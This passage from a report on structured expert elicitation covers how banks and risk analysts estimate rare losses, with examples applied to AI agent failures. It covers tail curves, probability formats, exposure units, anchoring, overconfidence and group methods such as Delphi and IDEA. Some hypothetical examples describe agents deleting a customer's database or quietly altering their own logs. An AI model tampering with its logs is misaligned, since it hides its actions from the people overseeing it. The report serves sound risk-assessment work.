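The objection matters because we cannot tell from the expert's two answers which curve is right. Two other common curves, the Weibull and the Pareto, can also fit a median of €20 million and a 95% quantile of €200 million exactly. The 1-in-1,000-year loss is about €390 million with the Weibull, €520 million with the lognormal and €600 million with the Pareto. The 1-in-10,000-year loss is about €740 million, €1.5 billion and €2.6 billion, respectively.

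Asking for a third quantile helps distinguish the lognormal from the Pareto only if that quantile is far enough into the tail. Both distributions give about €51 million at the 75% quantile. They differ clearly only beyond the 95% quantile, where the expert knows least.

In its 2008 exercise, the Basel Committee fitted a lognormal curve to nearly all the interval and percentile scenarios that needed one. It admitted that this was somewhat restrictive, but said that banks often used the lognormal and that it tended to fit actual losses well. That defence is reasonable for a comparison of 65 banks, but weaker when a bank uses the curve to decide how much capital to hold.

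Experiments with language models also suggest caution about fitting a lognormal curve. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) used between 100 and 1,000 test queries to predict the worst case among 10,000 to 90,000 later ones, meaning the query most likely to produce a harmful answer. Extrapolating from the riskiest test queries gave an average error of 1.67 on a logarithmic scale, compared with 2.37 for a lognormal curve. With only 100 test queries and 10,000 later ones, the two methods did about equally badly. With 1,000 test queries, the first method's error fell from 2.15 to 1.29, while the lognormal's hardly changed because the curve had the wrong shape.

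An AI agent's permissions often help the analyst choose the right curve. If an agent can pay out at most €100,000 a day and a person checks the payments every evening, the direct loss from fraudulent invoices has an upper limit. A lognormal curve has no upper limit, so it would include impossible losses. Losses from a leak of customer data have no such limit, so a heavy-tailed curve is more suitable for them.

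### Expressing very small probabilities

The questions so far rely on experts being able to tell a probability of 1 in 10,000 from 1 in 1,000,000, but most people have little feeling for the difference. *Valuing insurance against small probability risks* (2024), a review of experiments, cites research suggesting that people often treat a low probability as zero. This may help explain why many don't insure against rare disasters even when the price is below the expected loss.

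Overestimation is also common. The Forecasting Research Institute notes in *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)* that people tend to ignore very unlikely events until someone asks about them, and then give them too much weight. An elicitation exercise always asks about such events, so overestimation is a particular danger.

A common remedy is to use natural frequencies, such as "3 out of 1,000 customers", instead of percentages. The evidence that this helps is mixed. *Beyond Fracture Probability*, a review of how to explain the risk of broken bones to patients, concludes that people consistently find natural frequencies easier to understand. But *Use and Communication of Probabilistic Forecasts* (2014) describes a study by Joslyn and Nichols in which people understood a weather forecast better as a probability than as a frequency.

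The format can also change how large a risk seems. According to *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023), people generally see a percentage as less risky than the equivalent frequency, and a frequency with a small first number, such as "1 in 100", as less risky than an equivalent one with a larger first number, such as "10 in 1,000". People also sometimes think 1 in 700 is more likely than 1 in 500 because 700 is larger. The same source still recommends frequencies for probabilities below 1%, where percentages need awkward decimals, but advises against comparing "1 in X" figures with different values of X.

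Most of this research tested how people read probabilities, not how experts produce them. *How to Elicit Many Probabilities* (2013) describes a project in which specialist doctors estimated probabilities for cancer of the oesophagus, which is rare in the Netherlands. Frequencies were difficult to use because the doctors found it hard or impossible to picture 100 patients with a particular combination of characteristics. A plain line marked 0, 0.5 and 1 did not work well either. The doctors felt that it gave them little to go on, and they seemed to space their marks to look neat. On such a line, one in a thousand and one in a million would be practically the same point.

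A logarithmic scale gives each factor of ten the same amount of space, so it can show both very small and large values. There is little evidence on whether it improves estimates. In an experiment with 1,820 people, *Communicating personalized risks from COVID-19* found no significant difference between logarithmic and linear scales in how people responded to a 12% risk, which is far from rare.

Another remedy is to ask for odds in the form "1 in X" and to supply comparison events with known probabilities. This can greatly change the answers. In a Forecasting Research Institute survey of 912 college graduates, the median estimates were a 5% chance of human extinction by 2100 and a 2% chance of extinction caused by AI. The researchers then gave people from the same sample ten examples, including a coin landing on tails (1 in 2), death by lightning (1 in 300,000) and a newborn becoming US president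 (1 in 10 million), and asked them to fill in the X. The median answers were 1 in 15 million for extinction and 1 in 30 million for extinction caused by AI. A discussion of *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* describes the difference as six orders of magnitude.

The survey does not show which answers were better. The researchers changed the format and added the examples at the same time, so either could have caused the drop. The new medians were close to the rarest example, which suggests that some people picked a number near the end of the list. The follow-up tested members of the public, and specialists who have already thought about the probability may be less affected by these changes.

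An analyst running a panel on AI agents could separate the two effects by randomly assigning each expert to use percentages or "1 in X", with or without examples. The examples could be failures whose rates the company has already measured, such as the agent deleting the wrong file. Those rates should range from well below to well above the plausible answers. The analyst can check each answer by converting it into an expected number of incidents a year and asking the expert whether it still looks right.

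A panel on agent failures should also ask how many tasks will end in a serious incident, rather than how many will end safely. This recommendation is by analogy with an experiment in *Use and Communication of Probabilistic Forecasts*, where people had to decide whether to issue a warning for winds above 20 knots. They made few errors when they saw the probability of winds above 20 knots and far more when they saw the probability of winds below that speed.

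### Per year, per task or per deployment

A probability also needs a unit of exposure, such as a year or a task. *Presenting quantitative information about decision outcomes*, a guide for people who write medical decision aids, criticises statements such as "the chance of developing diabetes is 10%" because they do not specify the group of people. Its preferred version gives both the group and the period, such as 10% of people with pre-diabetes each year. For an agent, a 0.1% chance of a serious incident might be excellent if it applies to a whole year but disastrous if it applies to each task.

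Banks have long had to adjust loss figures for size. In the Basel Committee's 2008 exercise, the typical bank had 0.82 losses of €20,000 or more a year for each €1 billion of assets, and the middle half of banks had between 0.36 and 1.66. At the typical rate, a bank with €500 billion of assets could expect about 410 such losses a year. The Committee also scaled losses by income and capital, and cautioned that all these measures are imperfect.

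The use of a new AI agent can double in three months, which a bank's assets rarely do. Suppose an agent performs 100 million tasks in its first quarter and its use doubles every quarter, while the rate of serious incidents stays at one per 500 million tasks. The company should expect three incidents in the first year, when the agent performs 1.5 billion tasks, and 48 in the second, when it performs 24 billion. An expert's estimate of "three a year" would be right for the first year but too low by a factor of 16 for the second, even though the agent is no more dangerous.

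The chance of receiving an exceptionally dangerous query also grows with use. Each query has its own probability of producing a harmful answer. If p is the share of queries whose probability is above some threshold, the chance of receiving at least one such query among n is 1 − (1 − p)^n (*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, 2026). If one query in a million is above the threshold, the chance is 1% after 10,000 queries, 63% after a million and almost 100% after ten million.

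The formula assumes that future queries come from the same mix as the test queries. The researchers tested their forecasts on a single pool of 7,725 queries, made from 309 originals with 25 paraphrases each, and used 30% of them to predict the rest. In real use the mix changes, because users find new uses for an agent and some deliberately search for requests that will make it fail.

A rate per task is easier to reuse from one year to the next than a rate per year, but it can still change if tasks become longer or the agent gains access to payments. If one task takes five minutes and another takes two days, a rate per hour of work or per action may be more stable.

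The number of ordinary tasks can be a poor unit for measuring how often misuse happens. Suppose criminals try to misuse an agent 1,000 times a year and succeed ten times. If ordinary use grows tenfold while the criminals' attempts and successes stay the same, misuse per task falls by 90%, but there are still ten successful attacks a year. A better approach, which SaferAI uses in its cyber models, is to estimate the number of attempts and the chance that each succeeds.

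A rate per deployment (per business that installs the agent) suits failures that depend on how the business sets up the agent. For example, an agent can alter its own logs only if it has permission to write to them. If one customer in 1,000 grants that permission, the number of customers may matter more than the number of tasks each one runs. For a flaw in the model itself, the natural unit may be the model version, because all copies share the flaw.

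Insurers and regulators will usually still want a figure per year. The analyst can ask the experts on the agent for the rate per task and the company's planners for the number of tasks, and multiply the two for each quarter. If use is twice the forecast, the analyst can double the expected number of incidents without consulting the experts again, unless the new customers are giving the agent different work.

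## Anchoring and other biases in individual estimates

Experts can give biased estimates even when a question is well worded. The most thoroughly studied bias is anchoring, in which a number the expert has already seen pulls a later estimate toward it.

Tversky and Kahneman demonstrated anchoring with a wheel of fortune in *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974). They spun the wheel in front of their subjects and asked whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than the number that came up. Then they asked the subjects to estimate the percentage. The median estimate was 25% in the group that saw 10 and 45% in the group that saw 65. The numbers were irrelevant to the question, but the 55-point difference between them produced a 20-point difference between the median estimates, 36% as large. Paying subjects for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

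People also anchor on numbers they have worked out themselves. Tversky and Kahneman gave two groups of students five seconds to estimate a product. The median answer was 2,250 for 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 and 512 for the same numbers in ascending order. The correct answer is 40,320. The students probably multiplied the first few numbers and then adjusted upward too little.

Anchoring matters for scenarios with several parts because people tend to start from the probability of a single part. They overestimate the chance that every step of a chain succeeds and underestimate the chance that at least one of many components fails. In one experiment, most people preferred a bet with a 50% chance of winning to a bet on drawing at least one red marble in seven tries, with a 10% chance each time, even though the second bet wins 52% of the time. An expert may similarly underestimate the chance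 that a flaw appears at any of a thousand customers. It is safer to ask about one customer and calculate the overall probability by computer.

### How strong the effect is

Klein, Ratliff and colleagues (2014), in *Investigating Variation in Replicability*, gave 36 groups of participants four anchoring questions from a 1995 experiment, on quantities such as the height of Mount Everest and the population of Chicago. In every group and on every question, people who saw a high number gave higher answers than people who saw a low one. The difference ranged from 1.17 to 2.42 standard deviations, depending on the question. The 1995 figure was 0.93, but the original researchers calculated it differently, as an average over 15 questions.

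These anchors were deliberately far too high or too low, which probably made the effect larger. *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, an analysis of 2,601 results, found an average effect of 0.825 standard deviations, which was still large after correction for unpublished studies. The effect was weaker or absent when the anchor was a random number or measured a different kind of quantity. *Anchoring in economics*, which pooled 53 studies of the prices people would pay or accept, found a moderate effect, smaller than early studies had reported.

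The weaker results for random numbers offer a bank little reassurance, because the numbers in its workshops are relevant to the estimates. In *A Metastudy on Anchoring Effect Moderators*, an experiment with 1,968 people, anchors had less effect when they carried less information about the answer. Putting the anchor and the question on separate pages made little or no difference to the effect.

Expertise reduces anchoring but does not make it harmless. In the same experiment, people who felt they knew more about the subject were less affected. But *Anchoring effect* describes a study in which a prosecutor's sentencing demand influenced trial judges with an average of more than 15 years' experience. A bank also can't easily pick experts who resist anchors. In *Measurements of Susceptibility to Anchoring are Unreliable*, Röseler, Weber and colleagues analysed more than 50,000 anchored estimates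 and concluded that existing tests do not reliably measure a person's susceptibility.

### Anchors in a bank workshop

Meyer and Seibt, in *Biases in scenario analyses and how to mitigate them*, describe preparing a workshop for more than ten senior managers, whose time they valued at €30,000 to €50,000 an hour. The day before, they debated whether to show the managers all the available figures on losses and controls or only the scenario's storyline.

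Any figure that experts see before they give an estimate could become an anchor. *What insurers can learn from banks on scenario analysis* warns that experts tend to start from the previous year's assessment. An expert who sees last year's estimate of €100 million may ask only whether enough has changed to justify a different number, which is easier than working out how large the loss could be. If everyone does this, the estimate can stay near €100 million for years while the business doubles in size. A well-publicised loss at another bank can have the same effect, as can an example that the analyst put in the briefing pack only to show how to fill in the form.

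Suppose one panel's briefing pack contains an example loss of €100 million and another's contains one of €300 million. If the panels' answers differ by a third of that gap, roughly as in the wheel-of-fortune experiment, their estimates of the 95% quantile will be about €67 million apart. In the rogue-trading example, an increase of that size in the 95% quantile, from €200 million to €267 million, with the median still at €20 million, raises the 1-in-1,000-year loss by half, from €520 million to €780 million.

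Experts can still be biased by anchors when they make estimates as a group. In three studies, *The anchoring-bias in groups* found that cooperative groups were susceptible to anchors, though less so when they had to account for how they reached their decision.

### Ranges that are too narrow

In expert elicitation, overconfidence usually means giving a range that is too narrow. Tversky and Kahneman reported that in most studies, when people gave ranges meant to contain the true value 98% of the time, the value fell outside about 30% of the time. Professionals make the same mistake in their own fields. In 1992 Russo and Schoemaker questioned people in advertising, petroleum, money management and other fields. Ranges that should have contained the true value 90% or 95% of the time typically did so only 40% to 60% of the time.

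Tversky and Kahneman thought anchoring was part of the reason people give ranges that are too narrow. When asked for a high or low value, a person starts from a best guess and adjusts it too little. The Basel Committee gives the same explanation for why experts understate extreme losses, such as the 99.9th percentile.

However, the direction of the error can depend on how the question is asked. In another of Tversky and Kahneman's experiments, one group gave values that they thought the true answer had only a 10% chance of lying beyond. It lay beyond them 24% of the time, so the values were not extreme enough. A second group saw the first group's median values and estimated the chance that the true answer lay beyond each. Their estimates averaged 34%, but the true answer lay beyond the values only 26% of the time. They may have started from 50% and adjusted too little.

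A bank may get too low a figure if it asks experts for the loss at the 95% quantile, and too high a probability if it asks how likely a loss is to exceed €200 million. An analyst can ask half the experts the first question and half the second, then check how far the answers disagree.

If anchoring on a best guess makes people's ranges too narrow, asking for the best guess last should help. Several elicitation methods do this, including the IDEA protocol, in which experts make private estimates, discuss them and then revise them. Mandel, Collins and colleagues tested this ordering in three experiments with 550 members of the public (*Effect of confidence interval construction on judgment accuracy*, 2020). The order made no significant difference to the width of the ranges. After the researchers adjusted the ranges to 80% confidence, the ranges contained the true value only about 62% to 67%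 of the time. Best guesses were slightly more accurate when they came last, by 0.285 standard deviations overall, but the difference was significant in only one of nine separate tests. Experts might respond differently, but these results cast doubt on both the remedy and the anchoring explanation.

Letting experts choose their own level of confidence has somewhat better support. In the four-step interval question, experts give a realistic lowest value, a realistic highest value and a best guess, then say how likely the range is to contain the true value. *Reducing Overconfidence in the Interval Judgments of Experts* (Speirs-Bridge, Fidler and colleagues, 2010) reports three studies of this method, with 21, 24 and 34 experts in public health and ecology. Their 80% ranges contained the true value 68% of the time. Two of the studies suggested that the four-step question reduced overconfidence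 by 0.61 standard deviations compared with a three-step version that set the confidence level in advance. With so few experts, the plausible range for that reduction ran from 0.04 to 1.18, so the benefit could be close to zero.

The analyst then has to convert the ranges to a common level of confidence, such as 80%. Suppose an expert's best guess is four incidents a year, and they are 60% confident that the number is between two and ten. The usual rule is to multiply the distance from the best guess to each end of the range by 80 ÷ 60, which gives an 80% range of about 1.3 to 12. This is an approximation. If the expert's belief followed a normal curve, each distance would need to grow by about half instead of a third.

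Another proposal is to divide the possible answers into intervals and ask for the probability of each. *A simple remedy for overprecision in judgment* (2010) reported that this produced better ranges than asking for a range directly. Hu and Simmons (2023), in *Does Constructing a Belief Distribution Truly Reduce Overconfidence?*, suspected that people put some probability in every interval because the form seemed to require it. That would widen the range calculated from their answers without making anyone less sure. In ten experiments, they asked people for a best guess, had some of them assign probabilities to intervals, and measured everyone's confidence in the same way. Assigning the probabilities usually made people more confident. A bank may still want these answers for its model, but it should not expect them to correct overconfidence.

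Asking people why their estimate might be wrong has mixed results. Mandel and colleagues cite an experiment by Herzog and Hertwig in which people imagined that their first estimate was wrong, thought of reasons why, and then made a second. The average of the two was more accurate than when people simply estimated twice. Hu and Simmons also cite studies in which considering alternatives reduced overconfidence. But *Testing the effectiveness of debiasing techniques to reduce overprecision* found that neither counterarguments nor imaginary bets did much to widen people's ranges. Stretching the range automatically and then asking for the estimates again was more effective. Those experiments used general knowledge questions, and the right amount of stretching may differ for agent failures. A commenter on *An idea for getting approximately calibrated 50 subjective probability ranges* (2025) doubts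 that any mathematical correction will work consistently, because they consider the problem psychological.

A more drastic change is to stop asking for numbers. In More-Or-Less Elicitation, people make a series of choices on a computer, which calculates the range of values consistent with those choices. *More-Or-Less Elicitation* compared the method with eight direct methods in four experiments and found that it produced much less overconfidence and more accurate best guesses. In a test with 62 people, Clausen and Welsh, in *Multiple anchors and the MOLE*, found that the correlation with the anchor was 0.27 for direct estimates but only 0.02 for estimates made with this method. The results are promising for a panel on agent failures, although the experiments did not involve such rare events.

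In 1980 Lichtenstein and Fischhoff tested whether training with feedback improves calibration. People answered questions, stated their confidence and then saw how often they had been right. Those who were poorly calibrated at first improved, mostly after the first session, but the improvement carried over to only some other tasks. A panel on agent failures can practise on common failures, such as how often an agent abandons a task, but nobody can give timely feedback on a failure that happens once in ten million tasks.

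### Events that come to mind easily

Availability, which helped explain why people overlook missing branches of a fault tree, also affects estimates of frequency. Tversky and Kahneman asked people how many different committees of a given size they could form from ten people. The correct answer is 45 for committees of two and for committees of eight, because every choice of two people leaves a group of eight. The median estimate was 70 for committees of two and 20 for committees of eight, because small committees are easier to imagine.

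To estimate a loss that their bank has never suffered, experts have to imagine it. They may overestimate a rogue-trading loss because a colleague once worked for a rogue trader, and underestimate an obscure trade-settlement failure. The Basel Committee warns that personal and recent experience can push frequency estimates up.

News coverage makes this worse. The Federal Reserve, FDIC, OCC and OTS note that publicly reported losses tend to be the larger and more notable ones. Banks can get more complete data from a consortium, in which banks pool their loss records under standard rules, though these records usually contain less detail about causes. Showing them to experts is a sensible remedy for availability bias, but it also gives the experts more numbers to anchor on.

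### Answers that serve an interest

*Cognitive and Motivational Biases in Decision and Risk Analysis* (Montibeller and von Winterfeldt, 2015) distinguishes errors in thinking from the effects of motives. Motivational bias occurs when an expert's answer serves the interests of the expert or an employer. A better question will not help much if the expert knows the best answer and gives another. The bias can also be less deliberate. For example, a manager whose bonus depends on a trading desk may find reassuring evidence about the desk more convincing.

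A small change to an estimate can be worth a lot of money. In the rogue-trading example, suppose a manager lowers the 95% quantile from €200 million to €150 million, which a reviewer would find hard to call dishonest. The 1-in-1,000-year loss falls from €520 million to about €345 million. If this scenario alone set the bank's capital requirement, the bank could hold €175 million less capital, which would be worth €17.5 million a year at a required return of 10%.

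Some managers have a reason to overestimate risks. Meyer and Seibt worried that participants would use a workshop's results to get a larger budget. A head of security who wants more staff has little reason to play down the risk of a cyber attack, so participants' motives may conflict without cancelling out.

The usual remedy is to separate the people who produce the estimate from those who benefit from it. The Federal Reserve, FDIC, OCC and OTS required the unit that ran the AMA to be independent of business-line managers. The argument for this is based on incentives, and the agencies did not cite a trial showing that independence makes estimates more accurate. The drawback is that the trading desk's managers, who know its controls best, no longer make the estimate. They can still supply facts and argue their case to the people outside the desk who do.

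### What the banks did about bias

The Basel Committee's 2009 survey of 42 banks used a voluntary questionnaire sent out in May 2008. Of these banks, 38 used workshops to collect estimates. The table shows how many banks reported explicitly addressing each bias.

| Bias | All 42 banks | Europe (20) | North America (10) | Japan (7) | Australia (5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overconfidence | 17 (40%) | 7 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
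| Motivational bias | 14 (33%) | 5 | 5 | 2 | 2 |
| Availability | 13 (31%) | 6 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Anchoring | 11 (26%) | 2 | 6 | 1 | 2 |
| Partition dependence | 11 (26%) | 3 | 4 | 2 | 2 |

Each bias went unaddressed at most of the 20 European banks, even though their supervisors already regarded them as advanced. Only two addressed anchoring. The survey counted intentions, so a bank that gave its experts a short warning about bias could count the same as one that redesigned its questions. Some banks that left a box empty may also have used good questions without describing them as a defence against bias.

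### Loss data as evidence and as an anchor

In the same survey, 38 banks used their own losses as an input to scenario analysis, and 38 used losses at other firms. The Federal Reserve, FDIC, OCC and OTS later told banks to give participants both kinds of loss data. But each loss figure could anchor the participants' estimates.

Withholding the data would be a poor solution, because experts should change their estimates when they see relevant evidence. An expert who moves their estimate towards a peer bank's loss is biased only if they move it further than the evidence justifies. Overadjusting is likely if they see a few striking losses and nothing about how rare they were. Suppose ten similar banks had two rogue-trading losses above €200 million in ten years. An expert who sees only the two losses learns that such events can be enormous, but must also know that they occurred over 100 bank-years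 to see that the rate was about one in 50 bank-years.

Some analysts try to balance the evidence with opposed reference cases, such as one very small loss and one very large one. Bixter and Luhmann (2025), in *Judgment in the presence of multiple conflicting anchors*, found that people who saw both a low and a high anchor gave answers between those of people who saw only the low one and people who saw only the high one. The first anchor had more influence, unless people did a distracting task after each anchor. *How Multiple Anchors Affect Judgment* found that adding a moderate anchor could reverse the usual effect, so that an extremely high anchor led to lower estimates than a moderately high one.

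Opposed cases therefore don't reliably cancel out. The analyst also chooses where the middle is. The midpoint between €5 million and €500 million, for example, is about €250 million on a linear scale and €50 million on a logarithmic one. If an analyst does use such cases, it makes sense to vary their order between experts.

A better compromise is to ask for a private estimate before showing any loss figures, then present the data with the number of bank-years they cover and ask for a revision. The first estimate may become an anchor, so experts may revise too little. But the analyst keeps both estimates and can see how they changed after the experts saw the data. If every expert moves to within a few million euros of the largest loss in the data, the analyst should ask them why.

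### Likely anchors for AI agents

Experts on AI agents will often have seen benchmark scores, which are results on standard sets of test tasks. Suppose an agent completes 70% of the tasks in a hacking test. An expert estimating the chance that a criminal will break into a company with its help may start from 70% and adjust downward. But the two percentages measure different things, since the test may have had no defenders and real criminals choose their own targets.

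The score is still useful evidence, and some questions, such as SaferAI's, depend on results like it. An analyst can check for anchoring by giving some experts the percentage and others a description of the tasks the agent solved and failed. If only the first group's answers cluster near the percentage, those experts are probably anchoring on it.

A developer's published risk statement is another likely anchor. If it puts the rate of serious failures below one in a million tasks, few experts will start from one in a thousand. The developer may have the best data, but it also has an interest in the answer. The panel should make a first estimate without the statement, then read the statement alongside the test results behind it. Many experts will already have read the statement, so the analyst should ask each expert what they have read, including earlier forecasts by other panels.

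A recent incident can distort estimates through both anchoring and availability. After a widely reported case in which an agent deleted a customer's database, experts may anchor their severity estimates on the damage it caused and overestimate how often it will happen again. They may also give too little thought to failures that nobody has reported, such as an agent quietly altering its logs. The analyst can present the incident alongside the number of tasks that similar agents performed over the same period, and say whether the developer has since fixed the flaw.

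### The interests of AI experts

Nearly everyone who knows enough to estimate these risks has a stake in the result. A developer's staff may own shares in the company or want to release the product, both of which favour a low estimate. Its safety team may want a larger budget, which favours a high one. Outside safety researchers may find it easier to raise money and attract attention if the risk is serious. They are also more likely to have chosen the field because they were already worried. A panel of only these researchers could therefore give high estimates even if every member answered honestly.

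An insurer can use a high estimate to justify a higher premium, but an underwriter trying to win customers in a new market may prefer a low one. A vendor of software for monitoring agents benefits when people worry about agents, while a vendor whose product is built on an agent benefits when people feel reassured about them.

Excluding every expert who has one of these interests would leave a panel that knows very little, and having an interest does not show that an expert's estimate is wrong. The analyst can instead record each expert's employer, funding and investments before the exercise and compare the answers afterwards. Suppose the developer's staff estimate one serious failure per 50 million tasks and outside researchers estimate one per 500,000. The staff may be protecting their product, or they may know about a safeguard the researchers have never seen. The analyst should ask the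 staff to document any such safeguard and then let the researchers revise their estimates. If the answers still differ by a factor of 100, the analyst should report both, because an average would hide the disagreement from the people deciding whether to release the agent.

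## Group discussion, groupthink and anonymous rounds

In a survey the Basel Committee sent out in May 2008 and reported on in 2009, banks mostly collected scenario estimates in person. Of the 42 banks, 38 (90%) used workshops with several employees or business units, 29 (69%) held individual meetings, eight (19%) sent out questionnaires and one (2%) took votes. Banks could choose more than one method, so at least 25 used both workshops and individual meetings. All 20 European banks held workshops. Three of the seven Japanese banks used questionnaires, but none of the ten North American banks did.

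These categories don't distinguish workshops where people write down an estimate first from those where they announce it to the room. That difference greatly affects what a bank learns from its experts.

### What a workshop adds and how it fails

A workshop is useful because no single employee knows a whole scenario. In the rogue-trading case, the head of the desk knows how large a position can get, the back office knows how it checks confirmations, and a lawyer knows what the fines might be. Together they may think of a way for the loss to happen that none of them would have listed alone, such as a trader who used to work in the back office and still has his old password. The Basel Committee considers well-structured workshops effective at getting managers to identify their main risks. It is less clear that workshops produce good numerical estimates.

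One problem with group discussion is deference. The Actuary's *Calculated Risk* (2017) lists fear of looking unwise in front of superiors, the influence of formal and natural leaders, and experts' discomfort about discussing their own possible errors. A clerk who knows that his team skips confirmations on busy days is unlikely to mention it just after his manager has praised the controls.

Groups can also settle on an estimate too early. If the first speaker estimates a loss of €100 million and two others agree, the rest may only discuss whether to raise the figure slightly. The minutes then record agreement, even if one member privately expected a loss five times as large.

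Workshops also tend to pool facts poorly. In 1985 the psychologists Garold Stasser and William Titus gave groups of students information about candidates for student president, but gave each member only part of the evidence in favour of the best one, and most groups chose someone else. In later experiments, groups spent much of their time on facts that every member already knew. A facilitator can counter this by asking each person what they know that the others probably don't.

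### Groupthink, herding and learning from others

Groupthink is group agreement that comes from social pressure rather than evidence. Irving Janis, a psychologist at Yale, made the idea famous in *Victims of Groupthink* (1972). He wanted to explain why able advisers had supported disastrous plans, such as the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba in 1961. He argued that the danger is greatest when a close-knit group is under stress, has little contact with outsiders and has a leader who states a preference. Members keep their doubts to themselves, take silence as agreement and put pressure on anyone who objects. The group then considers few alternatives and doesn't plan for failure.

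Janis built his theory of groupthink from historical cases whose outcomes he already knew, and experiments have supported only parts of it. In 1977 Matie Flowers compared teams whose leaders encouraged discussion with teams whose leaders discouraged it. The teams with open leaders proposed more solutions and used more of the available facts, but how close the members were made no clear difference. Later experiments on closeness had mixed results. Experiments on students who meet for an hour are a weak test of a theory about presidential advisers, but the evidence that domineering leaders harm group decisions is stronger than the evidence that closeness does. Janis advised leaders not to state their preference at the start, and a bank can easily follow that advice.

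Herding is the tendency to believe something because many other people believe it. An expert may follow colleagues because they seem to know more, even if the group isn't close-knit and nobody applies pressure. If five experts speak in turn and the last four copy the first, the bank has five answers but only one person's information.

Experts can also have good reasons to move towards a colleague's estimate. Suppose a security engineer expects an agent to tamper with its logs once in ten years, then hears from an incident responder that a third of customers let the agent write to those logs. The engineer should now expect tampering more often.

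Groupthink, herding and learning all bring estimates closer together, so agreement alone doesn't show which of them occurred. The facilitator can ask everyone who changed their estimate during the discussion which fact changed their mind, and let them revise in private. An expert who agrees aloud but privately writes down the original number was probably giving in to pressure, while one who writes down the new number but can't give a reason for it was probably herding.

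### Four ways to run a panel

In an open workshop, participants hear the scenario, discuss it and suggest figures aloud, often with a risk manager or the most senior person chairing. The group settles on one answer when nobody objects any longer. An article in The Actuary recommends keeping the shared briefing but having each expert estimate the losses separately afterwards. Its reasoning is sound, but the article promotes a company's software and does not test this design.

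The Delphi method replaces the meeting with repeated rounds of anonymous estimates, and the experts never talk to one another. Between rounds, an organiser sends them a summary of the group's answers and invites revisions. In the classic version, the rounds continue until the answers are close enough, but Soares, Colson and colleagues (2024), in *Recommendations on the Use of Structured Expert Elicitation Protocols*, point out that there is no established definition of consensus. For single values, researchers have required anything from 51% to 80% of the experts to agree. The European Food Safety Authority avoids this problem by fixing the number of rounds in advance and combining the answers mathematically, whether or not the experts agree.

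Delphi weakens the influence of seniority, because nobody knows which estimate is the boss's, but it doesn't remove all social pressure. Green, Armstrong and Graefe (2007) warn in *Methods to Elicit Forecasts from Groups* that it may still lead to conformity, since experts can see how far they are from the rest. The experts also can't question one another. Hanea, Burgman and colleagues argue in *The Value of Performance Weights and Discussion in Aggregated Expert Judgements* that this makes misunderstandings harder to clear up. In their view, real improvement between rounds seems to depend on the organiser passing on the experts' reasons as well as their numbers.

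In the IDEA protocol, experts hold a discussion between two rounds of private estimates. They first investigate the question alone and answer it, usually in the four-step format. The facilitator shows everyone the answers without names, and the experts discuss the evidence, their reasoning and the meaning of the question. Each expert then gives a second private estimate, and an analyst combines the second estimates mathematically. Hanea and colleagues acknowledge that the discussion is not fully anonymous, because people who defend an estimate may reveal that it is theirs. But the second estimates are anonymous, and the experts don't have to agree.

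*A primer on expert elicitation with IDEA* (Jiang, Baribeau and colleagues, 2026), a guide for rare-disease researchers, describes four roles. The problem owner chooses the quantities to be estimated and recruits the experts, the coordinator oversees the exercise, the facilitator runs the session and the analyst processes the answers. Jiang and colleagues recommend video calls because experts tend to be less engaged when they take part by email. They expect preparation to take two weeks to four months, and the elicitation another two to six weeks. A developer could replace an agent's underlying model in that time, so a company should prepare its questions and recruit its panel before it needs them.

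SHELF, the Sheffield Elicitation Framework, also starts with individual estimates, but it ends with a single set of probabilities that the group has agreed on. Gosling (2018), in *SHELF*, a chapter of Dias, Morton and Quigley's *Elicitation* (2018), suggests five to ten experts and one or two days. The procedure has four main steps:

1. The experts declare their interests, practise on a trial question and discuss the evidence together, without giving any estimates.
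2. Each expert privately writes down a plausible range, then the median and the 25% and 75% quantiles. Another option is to distribute chips among ten intervals, with more chips for the more likely ones.
3. The facilitator collects the answers, labels them "expert 1", "expert 2" and so on, fits a curve to each and shows the curves to the group.
4. The group discusses why the curves differ and agrees on the distribution that a rational, impartial observer would hold after listening to the discussion.

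The imaginary observer lets experts agree on a distribution without giving up their own views. If two experts still disagree widely, the agreed distribution should be wide enough to reflect that. Soares and colleagues warn that consensus methods may still produce artificially narrow ranges, and that the observer helps only if the facilitator is experienced. Gosling acknowledges that a poor facilitator could influence the result more than a mathematical rule would, and that bored experts may accept anything after a few revisions. He also advises against showing the group a mathematical average straight away, because experts may adopt it to avoid arguing.

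Soares and colleagues suggest consensus methods for subjects with little evidence, where experts can build on one another's knowledge. They consider these methods less suitable when disagreement itself matters, for example because it shows where more research is needed. Rare failures of AI agents fit both descriptions, so IDEA seems the better choice because it includes discussion without requiring experts to agree.

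### Whether discussion improves accuracy

The most direct comparison of methods, *Comparing face-to-face meetings, nominal groups, Delphi and prediction markets* (Graefe and Armstrong, 2010), found no statistically significant difference in overall accuracy among the four. It tested each method with 11 groups, from a total of 227 people, and each group answered ten factual questions whose answers were percentages. In a nominal group, members write down their own estimates before and after a structured discussion, and in a prediction market they trade bets on the answer. Delphi was as accurate as ordinary meetings on eight questions and more accurate on two.

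The result is weaker evidence against discussion than it looks, because the researchers chose a task in which no member held facts that the others lacked, which removes the main reason to hold a meeting. With only 11 groups per method, they could also have missed a modest difference. Participants preferred talking in person to interacting by computer and, Graefe and Armstrong report, saw the face-to-face and nominal groups as highly cooperative and effective. If a bank asks its managers whether a workshop went well, they may therefore say yes even if the estimates are no better.

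The evidence for discussion is better when people make private estimates before and after it. Hemming, Walshe and colleagues (2018), in *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*, asked 76 people to predict 14 measurements on Australia's Great Barrier Reef, such as water temperature and the number of stranded turtles. They randomly assigned the participants to eight groups and scored their estimates once the true values were available. Of the 58 people who completed both rounds, 44 changed at least one best guess after the discussion. Of those 44, 36 became more accurate and eight became less accurate.

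The groups' combined ranges were also better calibrated after the discussion. Ranges meant to contain the true value 80% of the time did so 69% of the time before the discussion and 77% afterwards. The ranges did not become wider, so vaguer answers cannot explain the gain.

Averaging the estimates reduced error more than discussing them did. Before any discussion, the median score on Hemming and colleagues' error scale, where lower is better, was 0.042 for individuals and 0.032 for group averages. After discussion, the groups' median was 0.027, so averaging accounts for about two-thirds of the total improvement. Discussion's true share could be even smaller than the remaining third, because every group held a discussion and some people may have improved just by looking at the question again. No decision depended on the answers, so participants also had less reason to defend a position than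 bank managers do.

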